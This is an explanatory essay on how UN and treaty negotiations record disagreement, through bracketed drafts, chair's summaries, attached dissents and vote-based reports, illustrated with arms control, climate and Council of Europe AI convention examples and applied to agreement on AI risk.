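# How negotiating bodies record disagreement, and what this means for agreement on AI risk

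## What consensus means and where disagreement can be recorded

International negotiations usually end in a written text: a treaty, a resolution, a declaration or the report of a meeting. In most UN bodies, delegates try to adopt that text by consensus, meaning without a vote and with nobody present formally objecting. Often they cannot agree on every sentence, so diplomats have developed a few ways to issue a text anyway and record the disagreement, either inside the text or beside it. Delegates have much to disagree about in talks on artificial intelligence. The Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), found no consensus among governments and companies about the risks, the safeguards or who should set them.

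### Consensus, unanimity and majority vote

A standard legal definition of consensus comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created an authority to manage deep-seabed mining. Article 161(8)(e), in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*, defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". Silence therefore counts as consent, and a state can dislike a text, explain why, and still be part of the consensus on it.

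Unanimity differs from consensus in that it is the result of a vote in which nobody votes against, though some may abstain. UNCITRAL (2007), a note by the secretariat of the UN Commission on International Trade Law on the commission's working methods, draws this distinction and collects the advice of UN lawyers on what consensus means. The commission's own reports had not always distinguished the two. In 1973 its report recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous, but its African members protested in another UN body that they had expressed a reservation about one paragraph and that there was no consensus on it.

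In the committees of the UN General Assembly, a proposal passes if most of the members "present and voting" support it, and members who abstain count as not voting. In November 2026, one of these committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 delegations in favor were 58 percent of those counted as voting and 43 percent of the 183 that took part.

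The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chair tests for consensus. When agreement seems near, the chair asks whether there is consensus and, if no delegation objects, declares, "It is so decided." To stop this, a delegation raises its flag and states clearly that it objects. If the chair announces a decision anyway, the delegation has to repeat the objection.

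What happens after a member objects depends on the body's rules. In most UN organs any member can demand a vote, so an objection only sends the decision to a vote. The United States and a few other states blocked consensus on a declaration about pandemics in September 2026. The General Assembly adopted it in October by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions, as allAfrica (2026) reported. Delegates call for votes less often than one might expect. UNCITRAL agreed at its first session, in 1968, to decide by consensus where possible and by vote otherwise. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, in 1978, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

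Other bodies cannot fall back on a vote, either because they allow decisions only by consensus or because they never agreed on a voting rule. The parties to the UN climate convention apply draft rules of procedure without the clause on majorities, and two conventions on hazardous chemicals, the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, adopted their rules with that clause in square brackets. In these bodies, one objection is enough to stop a decision or change its wording. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in November 2026 on further talks about autonomous weapons, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because Russia would not accept "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

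### Why a veto makes a record of dissent useful

Suppose a government dislikes one sentence in a forty-page text, in a body where any member can block adoption. If it objects, it may block the whole text. Kulovesi and colleagues warn that a delegation must be very certain before it does this; many have to consult their capital first. If it stays silent, the text passes, but other governments can later quote the sentence as something everyone accepted. A third option, recording its dissent, lets the government keep its position while the others get their text.

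UN practice lets states record disagreement without blocking consensus. According to the lawyers' reading in the UNCITRAL note, a state that expresses a reservation when a decision is made gives qualified assent, which does not prevent adoption, and the report of the meeting customarily sets out dissents "generally in the words of the dissenter". In 1987, France let UNCITRAL recommend a draft convention on bills of exchange by consensus, but declared that the draft had shortcomings that would deter states from joining and asked for its statement to appear in full in the report.

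The law of the sea convention goes further and makes a record of disagreement compulsory. When a proposal that needs consensus comes before the seabed authority's 36-member council, the president has 14 days to find out whether anyone would formally object. If so, the president convenes a conciliation committee of at most nine members within three days, and the committee has another 14 days to look for wording that nobody would formally object to. If it fails, it must report the grounds of the opposition. Wolfrum (1995) explains in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* that a 1994 agreement considerably changed how the authority takes decisions, to make the seabed regime acceptable to more states. The agreement set aside the original two-thirds and three-fourths majorities in the council but kept the definition of consensus.

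When UNCITRAL chose consensus in 1968, some governments argued against pursuing it whatever the consequences or merely to satisfy a dissident minority. One suggestion was that the commission would work much faster if it sent alternative texts to a diplomatic conference and let the conference choose.

### What standing a document can have

A dissent recorded in a treaty matters more than the same dissent recorded in workshop notes, so it helps to know how UN bodies rank their documents.

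When a body *adopts* a text, it accepts the text as its own. UN lawyers distinguish between adoption "without a vote", which may mean that delegations want to keep some distance from the text, and adoption "by consensus", which suggests that they worked towards it together. The distinction is political, since a decision has the same legal status however the body reached it.

A body that *endorses* a text approves something that others wrote, such as a committee's recommendations. *Taking note of* a text is weaker than endorsing it. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) calls both terms neutral, expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". A government therefore overstates the Assembly's support if it cites a report that the Assembly "noted" as if the Assembly had approved it.

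An *annexed* text is harder to classify, because annexing it determines only where it appears. To know its status, one has to read the sentence that attaches it. In 1971 the Assembly annexed a committee's conclusions on consensus to its own rules of procedure, with the weak endorsement that they were useful and worthy of consideration. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 is also an annex, to a resolution called the Pact for the Future, yet the Assembly treats it as containing the Assembly's own decision to start a UN dialogue on AI.

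Papers *issued under the chair's name* rank lowest and commit nobody else. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created a UN scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue, uses both a low and a high rank within two paragraphs. It requires the two co-chairs of each dialogue to draft a summary. For the second dialogue, it also calls for "common understandings" on priorities, on which the co-chairs must consult governments and get their agreement.

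None of these ranks makes a text binding. A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol, and a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Adoption only fixes the wording. Each state must then consent separately, usually by ratifying the text or acceding to it, which is why France could choose not to block a draft convention without taking on any duty. A treaty can also give a body powers in advance. For example, the seabed council may adopt mining rules and apply them provisionally before the full membership approves them.

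Wide support does not show that a text is legally binding. The pandemic declaration won 153 votes, but allAfrica describes it as "political and non-binding". The Assembly adopted its 2025 resolution on AI by consensus, but Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, call it largely non-binding. They contrast it with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that has far fewer participants but binds the states that join.

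### Four devices, four questions

Negotiators have four main ways to record what they could not settle. *Bracketed text* puts square brackets around the words in a draft that are not agreed. In 1972 UNCITRAL could not reach consensus on parts of a draft convention about time limits for claims in international sales, so it bracketed those provisions and left them to a diplomatic conference. A *chair's summary* is an account of the meeting for which only the chair is responsible. An *attached dissent* leaves the main text unchanged and adds a statement, footnote or annex from whoever disagrees. A *non-consensus report* is issued without everyone's approval, either because a majority voted for it or because its authors did not need the governments' consent.

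The same four questions apply to each.

| Device | Who writes it? | Who must accept it? | Does it name dissenters? | What can the next meeting do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed text | Delegations supply the wording; the chair or secretariat compiles it | Nobody accepts the bracketed words; delegations accept only that the draft goes forward | Usually not | Choose, rewrite or delete the words in brackets |
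| Chair's summary | The chair | Only the chair | Usually not | Draw on it or ignore it, but not cite it as agreed |
| Attached dissent | The dissenting state | No state may block the main text; nobody has to accept the dissent | Usually | Treat the main text as settled, subject to the stated limits |
| Non-consensus report | A drafting group or independent authors | A majority, or the authors alone | If there is a recorded vote or a signed dissent | Build on it, though outvoted states may refuse to start from it |

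Practice does not always follow the table. For instance, UNCITRAL members have sometimes insisted that their names and objections appear in a footnote to a draft provision, though this is uncommon, according to the secretariat's note.

### Three kinds of disagreement about AI risk

Governments may disagree about the facts of AI risk, about values, or about the legal form of an agreement. Disagreements about facts concern how likely a given harm is and how soon it might come. Disagreements about values concern which harms matter most. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, the Secretary-General put the safety of children first, the president of the General Assembly spoke about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and other participants stressed the digital divide or human rights, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance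 system* (2026). These speakers could agree on how likely each harm is and still want different agreements. Disagreements about legal form concern whether an agreement should be binding or voluntary. The CCW's 128 parties put off that choice in their November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

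Governments may disagree about facts, about values, or about whether to accept a binding rule, and these disagreements have different remedies. New evidence can narrow a dispute over facts. It helps much less with a dispute over values, where a longer list of harms or a trade between priorities may work better. A government that agrees on both the facts and the priorities may still refuse a binding rule because it does not want rivals or courts to enforce it. In practice, the three are easy to confuse. A government that wants no treaty has some reason to say that the science is uncertain, since expressing doubt is easier than refusing outright.

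### One sentence, five states

Suppose that five invented states, Averra, Belmar, Corvia, Dunmark and Estova, are drafting a declaration on AI. Averra proposes this sentence:

> Loss of human control over advanced AI is likely within twenty years, and states shall treat it as their first priority.

Belmar agrees. Corvia thinks the evidence supports only "possible", which is a dispute over fact. Dunmark accepts "likely" but wants "a priority", because it cares at least as much about fraud and surveillance, which already harm its citizens. Estova accepts the forecast and the ranking but wants "should" instead of "shall", so that nobody can read the sentence as a legal duty.

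With *bracketed text*, the draft would read:

> Loss of human control over advanced AI is [likely] [possible] within twenty years, and states [shall] [should] treat it as [their first] [a] priority.

The next meeting starts with three choices, each between two wordings, which allow eight possible sentences. A delegate who missed the first meeting can see exactly which words are in dispute, but cannot tell that Corvia wants "possible", or whether this is because Corvia doubts the evidence or because it fears what the sentence could lead to.

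A *chair's summary* might put it this way:

> Several delegations considered loss of human control likely within twenty years and called for binding duties. One found the evidence insufficient. Others pointed to more immediate harms or preferred voluntary measures.

This record gives the reasons for the disagreement without naming who disagreed. The chair wrote "several" when there were only two. The record also leaves the next meeting without a draft sentence to finish, so somebody will have to write one again.

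If the five use an *attached dissent*, Averra's sentence stands unaltered and nobody blocks it. Below it comes a note:

> Corvia does not believe the evidence shows that loss of control is likely. Dunmark gives equal priority to harms that AI already causes. Estova understands "shall" as a political commitment, not a legal duty.

This version gives the most information if people read the note. Anyone who quotes the main text alone will report that five states agreed, although only two accept the sentence as written.

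For a *non-consensus report*, suppose that the five can vote under the General Assembly's committee rules. Averra and Belmar vote in favour, Corvia votes against, and Dunmark and Estova abstain. The sentence passes with the support of two states out of five, and the report would introduce it like this:

> The meeting adopted the following paragraph by 2 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions.

If Estova had voted no, the vote would have been tied two to two, and the proposal would have failed under the same rules. A recorded vote would name each state but would list both Dunmark and Estova simply as abstaining. One abstained over values and the other over legal form, and a later reader could tell the difference only if each had spoken to explain its vote.

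## Bracketed text: marking the words that are not agreed

In the five invented states' draft declaration, each pair of brackets contained a simple choice between two wordings. Real drafts are harder to read because negotiators put brackets inside brackets, offer whole paragraphs as options and sometimes bracket an entire treaty. IIED's *Climate negotiations terminology* (2026) explains the structure and vocabulary of such texts to participants in the UN climate talks, including delegates from the least developed countries.

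### How to read a bracketed draft

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated a treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. Its *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the basis for the last round of talks, contains nearly every kind of bracket.

The simplest kind is a single pair of brackets around a few words. Under Article 11, each party would have to preserve "health [and the environment]". Delegates had provisionally accepted a duty to protect health, but had not agreed to include the environment. Bracketing even two words can leave the strength of a duty unsettled. Under Article 15, each party "shall [seek to] ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. If the bracketed words stay, a government only has to try to ensure this.

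When delegates want different phrases, each phrase gets its own brackets, with a slash between them. Article 8 dealt with accountability for "[violations of human rights]" or for "[adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law]". The second phrase is wider, because an AI system could damage an election without violating any particular person's rights.

Brackets can also sit inside other brackets. Article 15 provided legal safeguards for people "[where an artificial intelligence system ... takes decisions [or acts] impacting on human rights]". Delegates first had to decide whether to keep this condition and, if they did, whether it should cover acts as well as decisions. Deleting everything in the brackets would have created the strongest duty, because the safeguards would then have applied to any AI system. A reader therefore cannot assume that bracketed words would make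 a treaty stricter.

When delegates dispute a whole paragraph, they write out competing versions. Under the United Nations' *Editorial Manual*, every version goes in square brackets. The first keeps the paragraph's ordinary number and the others follow as *bis*, *ter*, *quater* and so on. Because the first version is bracketed too, its author gains no formal advantage from proposing it first. The Council of Europe used lettered options instead. In UN climate drafts, one option is sometimes "no text", meaning that some delegations want no provision on the subject. Without that option, a later reader might think that everybody wanted a provision and disagreed only about its wording.

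Most brackets do not show who asked for them. Some drafts add the name of a state or group after its proposal, but the Council of Europe's draft credited only the secretariat, for wording the committee had asked it to supply. Without such names, readers need an account from someone who was in the room. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN conferences, described delegates working through a section on armed conflict for the 1995 world conference on women. Cuba objected to a mention of the Secretary-General's plan for women in the UN secretariat, and the EU and Canada objected to "equitable geographical distribution" in peacekeeping missions. In the section's next paragraph, delegates removed the outer brackets but kept the inner ones around references to foreign occupation and war crimes, because they had agreed to include the paragraph but not yet those references.

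A chair can also put one pair of brackets around a whole draft. A Canadian finance official described such a text, from trade negotiations, to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, 2008). The chair had written the text and explained in an introductory note that everything in it was bracketed. Delegates could discuss it without appearing to have accepted any of it.

Even words outside brackets are not final, because negotiators usually work on the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The cover page of the Council of Europe's draft made all its provisions subject to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", meaning that governments could still reopen them after reviewing them at home. The rule makes concessions less risky, because a government can accept an inspection clause it dislikes in return for a funding clause, and withdraw its acceptance if the funding clause is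 dropped. But it also lets any government reopen a paragraph that everyone else thought was finished.

### How brackets come off

Negotiators can give up one piece of bracketed text in return for another. In the nuclear test ban talks, China wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. It dropped this demand in 1996 in return for a clause that allows a later review conference to consider the idea if a party asks. The other states got a complete ban for the time being.

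Negotiators can also delete the disputed words. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 had a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers who report harm from AI systems, but it was gone by the following spring. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the legal affairs committee of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed adding an article in almost the same words. The governments adopted the treaty without one.

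A third way is to make the wording vaguer. Another bracketed clause in the December draft would have required each party to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The adopted treaty only requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban, and each party judges for itself which uses are incompatible. Ævarsdóttir's committee asked for the stronger wording back but did not get it. Both sides can claim something from the compromise, because the words "moratorium or ban" are still in the treaty, but a government can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

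If thousands of words are still in dispute and time is short, the chair may write a draft without brackets, choosing among the options or inventing new wording. Delegates then have to decide whether they can accept the whole text, rather than which phrases they prefer. A delegation that has objected to fifty phrases may not want to be known for rejecting a treaty. Chairs tried this in the talks on nuclear tests and on biological weapons, after years of negotiating over heavily bracketed drafts.

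### The nuclear test ban, 1994–96

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus and had 61 members at the time. They worked from a *rolling text*, a draft that contains both agreed and disputed wording and that delegates revise from session to session. The CCW group on autonomous weapons has also used one.

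By September 1994 the rolling text had 95 pages and over a thousand pairs of brackets, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks. The institute found that much of the bracketed language concerned small differences of emphasis, alternative drafting and punctuation. There were far fewer political disputes, but they were serious, because each nuclear power was using brackets to protect its own arsenal. France and Britain, for example, wanted to be able to conduct safety tests "in exceptional circumstances".

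When delegates returned in January 1996, the text had 1,200 brackets. The previous month, the UN General Assembly had called by consensus for a treaty to be ready in 1996, which the Acronym Institute thought impossible unless the negotiators changed how they worked. The chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, first had them focus on a few central issues, starting with on-site inspections. On 28 June he presented a complete treaty text of his own. The United States urged the members to send it to the General Assembly unchanged, according to the Conference on Disarmament's record of the debate.

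India would not accept it. The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests* reported that India objected because the nuclear powers had not committed to a timetable for dismantling their weapons. India also objected to the clause on entry into force, which made the treaty depend on ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India. Ramaker told the conference on 20 August that there was no consensus, although many delegations could accept the draft despite their concerns. In his view, the draft represented "the very limits of what could be negotiated" (ScienceBlog, 1996).

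That would normally have ended the matter in a body that needs consensus, but the General Assembly can vote. Australia took the same text to New York, where the Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

The vote bypassed India's veto on adopting the treaty but left in place the entry-into-force clause, which lets any of the 44 states prevent the treaty from taking effect. ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats, listed eight of these states that had not ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brings the number to nine, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after the vote.

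The treaty has achieved something. The United States kept up its halt on nuclear tests even after the Senate refused to approve ratification. But all five declared nuclear powers had stopped testing before the Assembly voted, so it is hard to tell how much of their later restraint is due to the treaty.

### The biological weapons protocol, 1995–2001

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but contains no measures to check that its parties comply. In 1995 an "Ad Hoc Group" of those parties started meeting in Geneva to negotiate a protocol containing such measures, and from the summer of 1997 it too used a rolling text. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (2000) marked the text as "without prejudice to the positions of delegations". The group made substantial progress, but several important disputes had brought it almost to a halt, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group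 in Washington.

In early 2001 the text still had about 1,400 brackets, and negotiators hoped to finish before a review conference in November. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had been consulting delegations in private for months. On 30 March he issued a 210-page "composite text" that proposed a solution to every outstanding issue.

Delegations disagreed about whether to use the chair's draft. The EU, Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed it as a basis for further work, though it did not meet all their concerns. The Acronym Institute reported that China, Iran and Pakistan wanted to treat it as "reference" material and continue with the rolling text. One reason to prefer the rolling text, even with its 1,400 brackets, is that a delegation's wording stays in it until the delegation agrees to give it up. A chair's draft may already leave that wording out, and the delegation then has to persuade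 everyone else to put it back.

Even so, the session that considered Tóth's text closed on 11 May with applause and some sense of accomplishment, according to *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001). In July, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The other parties did not go ahead without the United States. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the convention still has no formal verification system.

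Mahley objected to the whole approach, so better wording in the disputed passages would probably not have satisfied him. Tóth's draft contained no warning of this, but before its release the Acronym Institute had pointed out that the new US administration was reviewing its policy on biological weapons and seemed to be moving away from multilateral treaties.

### Draft rule 42 and the climate talks

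Brackets around a rule of procedure can be more important than brackets around any single policy. The parties to the UN climate convention have never adopted draft rule 42 of their rules of procedure, which covers voting. One alternative in the draft would have let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance once the parties had tried and failed to reach consensus, while the other would have required consensus on nearly all such matters.

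The parties tried to settle this before and during their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, but could not. The deadlock is hard to break because Article 7 of the convention requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that wants to keep its veto can block the introduction of voting. In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed to get round this by amending the convention itself, which three-quarters of the parties can do by vote as a last resort. The parties have not adopted that proposal.

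Some rule has to apply while text is in brackets, even though negotiators generally think of brackets as a way to postpone a choice. Here that rule was consensus, which is close to what the opponents of voting wanted, so only the supporters of voting needed a decision.

Despite this, countries have agreed on a climate treaty. A week before the 2015 Paris conference opened, *It's all in the brackets* (Lawson, 2015) described the negotiating text, which had 31 pages of options for the agreement itself and 28 pages of draft decisions to go with it. The parties adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus on 12 December. The treaty is binding but lets each government choose its own emissions target. Giving governments that choice was one way to settle a dispute for which no single wording would have had everyone's support, and the Council of Europe's negotiators later did something similar with AI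 companies.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty on AI could cover only governments' own conduct, or it could also require governments to apply its rules to private companies. Companies develop most advanced AI systems, so this choice largely determines how much the treaty can achieve.

The early drafts had no brackets around the question of whether the convention should cover private actors, so a reader who looked only for brackets would have thought that governments agreed. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), which the chair of the negotiating committee prepared in January, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It had a separate chapter of duties for public authorities, but it covered companies as well. The sentence had no brackets because the chair had written it as a starting point for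 negotiation. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July, did not mention public or private actors in its article on scope. An asterisk beside the article showed that it was the chair's proposal and that the committee had not yet discussed it.

By December there were three options. The table compares them with the first draft and with the text that governments finally adopted.

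| Text | Duties for public authorities | Duties for private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft, January 2023 | The convention applies, with a separate chapter of duties | The convention applies, but the separate chapter covers companies only when they act for a public authority |
| Option A, December 2023 | The convention applies | The convention applies in the same way |
| Option B, December 2023 | The convention applies | Each party takes "appropriate steps" to realise the convention |
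| Option C, December 2023 | The convention applies, and each party takes "all appropriate measures, including legislation" | The convention applies, but each party only takes steps to address risks "progressively" |
| Adopted text, Article 3(1) | The convention applies | Each party must address the risks, and declares how it will do so |

Governments reached the final compromise in a drafting group open only to potential parties. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the negotiations for the Parliamentary Assembly, could attend the plenary meetings but not this group. She reported that some of the last compromises, particularly the one on scope, came to the plenary with "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

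The result was Article 3(1)(b), which obliges every party to address the risks from private companies' use and development of AI. Each party must declare, on signing or ratifying, whether it will apply the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration later, so a government could move to full coverage of companies, or away from it, without amending the treaty.

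Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's treatment of private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it, which included several countries from outside Europe. The three options in the December draft did not name the governments behind them, so an outsider could not tell from them which governments wanted to exempt companies. Governments now have to state their choices in public declarations. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three of these. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same, through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

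Twenty states and the EU have signed the convention. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only two signatories have ratified it, the EU on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November showed no further ratifications in entries up to the 9th. The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least two of the three missing ratifications have to come from members.

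The main objection to Article 3(1)(b) is that it weakened the treaty. Ævarsdóttir's committee wrote that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole", because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. It also argued that human rights law already obliges states to protect people from abuses by companies, so the treaty should not have made the method optional. The committee called on all member states to declare that the treaty's principles and obligations apply to companies in full. It hoped that reporting requirements and peer pressure would lead the remaining states to do the same over time.

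The argument for the concession is that a stricter article might have kept important states out. The committee considered the treaty's global reach part of its value, and accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal systems. This argument is plausible but hard to check, since the options do not show which governments would have refused to sign. Five states from outside Europe have signed, but none has ratified, so the convention would not yet bind any of them even if it were in force. The EU's declaration relies on a law the EU had already passed. The concession may well have brought in more signatures, but there is little sign yet that it has led any government to regulate companies more than it otherwise would have.

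### Do many brackets predict failure?

The number of brackets in a draft is only a rough guide to its chances of adoption, though people who follow negotiations often use it to judge how badly the talks are going. A draft with no brackets is usually closer to adoption than one with a thousand. But the test ban text had 1,200 brackets eight months before the General Assembly adopted the treaty, and the biological weapons text had about 1,400 in the year the protocol failed. That gap is much too small to explain the different outcomes.

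A count of brackets can mislead because it gives every bracket the same weight. In the Council of Europe's December draft, the short article on "safe innovation" contained ten pairs of brackets, some around a single letter or word, although it did little more than encourage governments to let developers test AI systems under supervision. The dispute over whether the treaty covered private companies accounted for only three pairs, which enclosed the labels "Option A", "Option B" and "Option C". Counting methods may also differ, since the 1994 figure for the test ban is for pairs of brackets, while the reports for 1996 and 2001 refer only to "brackets".

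Whether the number of brackets is rising or falling may not predict the outcome any better than the total does. Delegates negotiating a treaty against plastic pollution met in Geneva in August 2025 with a 22-page draft. Within days it had grown to 35 pages, and the number of brackets had risen almost fivefold to nearly 1,500, Agence France-Presse reported at the time. The session ended without a treaty. But the test ban text also gained brackets between 1994 and 1996, if the two counts are comparable, and that treaty was adopted.

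Later events in Geneva suggest that the brackets reflected the deadlock more than they caused it. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, removed most of them by writing a new draft on 13 August. The main dispute was whether the treaty should limit the production of plastic or deal only with waste, and his draft left out limits on production. Governments that wanted limits rejected it, and some oil-producing states were unhappy with it for other reasons. A revised draft two days later also failed to win agreement.

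The plastics negotiators also had no easy way to outvote a minority. Their provisional rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but several governments had disputed that rule since 2023, much as others had disputed draft rule 42. Supporters of the test ban faced one determined opponent in Geneva, but they had a majority in New York and could vote there. The opponent of the biological weapons protocol was a state that the others did not want to proceed without. Who opposes a treaty's central idea, and whether the others can and will go ahead without them, is probably a better guide to how such talks will end than the number of brackets. Both questions were still open in the plastics talks when delegates met again in February 2026. At that one-day session they elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, and did not negotiate the text.

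## Chair's summaries: recording views that nobody has to adopt

Brackets are useful only if delegates have a draft and are willing to keep working on it. If they have no draft, or will not adopt the one they have, the chair can still publish a summary. The summary needs nobody's approval because the chair alone is responsible for what it says.

### How a chair writes one

Most of the material in a chair's summary comes from speeches and written submissions. Organisations and individuals sent 1,532 submissions, according to the UN's *FAQ*, before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments and others who had signed up in advance spoke in the thematic sessions, and the UN organisers hoped to draw possible priorities for the summary from their remarks. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published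 the 18-page summary on 8 September.

A chair often shows a draft to the delegations most likely to complain about it, but decides alone which complaints to accept. A delegation can only ask for a change or say afterwards that the summary is wrong, whereas in a bracketed draft it can keep its own wording in the text.

Chairs still have reasons to be careful. They need the goodwill of the same delegations at the next meeting, and a body may be able to deny a chair's summary official status even if it cannot veto the text. In 2023, at a meeting to prepare a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran objected even to listing the chair's factual summary among the meeting's documents, and the chair withdrew it.

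### "Some", "many" and "a few"

Summaries rarely name governments, so readers learn how much support a view has mainly from words such as "some", "many" and "a few delegations". UN practice attaches no fixed numbers to these words, but delegates read them closely, and a government in the minority would much rather be one of "some" than "a few".

Suppose that a hundred states attend a meeting and twenty of them speak about inspections of AI companies. Twelve speakers are in favour, five are against and three are unclear. The chair could write that most speakers supported inspections, or that some states did, since twelve is only 12 percent of those present. But if one of the five opponents was speaking for a bloc of forty states, including itself, then 44 states opposed inspections and twelve supported them. "Most speakers were in favour" would still be accurate, but a reader could easily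 conclude that more states supported inspections than opposed them.

Blocs of this kind are common. The Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries, has more than 130 members and often makes one statement for all of them. Silence is also a problem, because a state that says nothing in a debate has not taken a side, and the chair has to guess its view or leave it out.

Even an exact count can mislead if a few states matter more than the rest. The president's account of the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recorded that a majority of the parties wanted specified timelines for the final phase of nuclear disarmament. The minority included states with nuclear weapons, the only states that could carry out such a timeline. A summary of talks on advanced AI could mislead in the same way if it reported that "a few" states opposed a limit on training large models, when most of the companies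 that train them were based in those states.

### A chair's text is a proposal

Chairs also write drafts of agreements, called chair's texts. Unlike a chair's summary, which describes what participants said, a chair's text proposes what they should agree to. Examples include Ramaker's draft of the nuclear test ban and Tóth's draft of the biological weapons protocol. The chair of the CCW group on autonomous weapons has also drafted text for delegates to negotiate.

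The best-known example comes from the conference that produced the 1982 law of the sea convention. After its 1974 session in Caracas, the conference had long lists of competing proposals and no common draft. In 1975 its president, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chair of each of the three main committees to write a single text on that committee's subjects. The chairs issued their texts together as the "Informal Single Negotiating Text". Amerasinghe described it as a procedural device that committed no delegation and did not count as an accepted compromise.

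It still changed the negotiation, because most delegates found it easier to amend the draft than to start again. A government could no longer leave its own proposal on the list and wait. The chairs had gained a good deal of power that nobody had voted to give them.

In 1977, at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, Jens Evensen of Norway led open-ended talks on deep-seabed mining that produced a compromise. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee responsible for the subject, then changed important parts of the compromise before it went into the next version of the negotiating text. The American delegation protested at the changes and how he had made them. In 1978 the conference decided that chairs could not revise the text on their own initiative. Changes had to come out of the negotiations and have enough support in the plenary to improve the prospects of consensus.

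That rule would make little sense for a summary, because a delegation can dismiss a bad summary as the chair's opinion, while a bad text drafted by the chair may become the treaty. The law of the sea conference adopted its convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and much of the wording came from the informal drafts.

### Two meetings that split their results

A body can adopt the part of a document that everyone accepts and leave the rest as its chair's summary. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did this in 2010. The treaty, opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges its parties to negotiate towards disarmament. The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and, by custom, adopt the outcome by consensus.

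In 2010 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on what to do next but not on how well governments had kept their earlier promises. They adopted a 64-point action plan by consensus. The same final document included a review of past performance, but this was the responsibility of the conference's president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, who described what had happened to the best of his knowledge. In the action plan, the nuclear powers promised faster progress on disarmament and agreed to a request to report on it in 2014. Cabactulan's review recorded that a majority wanted timelines.

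The UN's working group on cybersecurity went further in March 2021 by using two documents. The group was open to all UN members and discussed how states should behave when using information technology. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) explains that members could agree on a final report only by dividing a text they had worked on for months into a consensus section and a chair's summary. The agreed section described the summary's contents as "diverse perspectives", "new ideas" and "important proposals", so the ideas stayed on record even though not every member supported them.

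Much of the disputed material was about international law. Most states accepted that it applies to cyber operations, but they disagreed about how. Global Partners Digital (2021), a group that works on human rights and technology, reported that contested references to international law went into the summary, along with detailed guidance on voluntary norms. The group considered this a setback. The agreed report still mentioned the possibility of new binding rules, but vaguely and as something that not all states accepted. A consensus text can therefore also record a disagreement, if everyone agrees on how to describe it.

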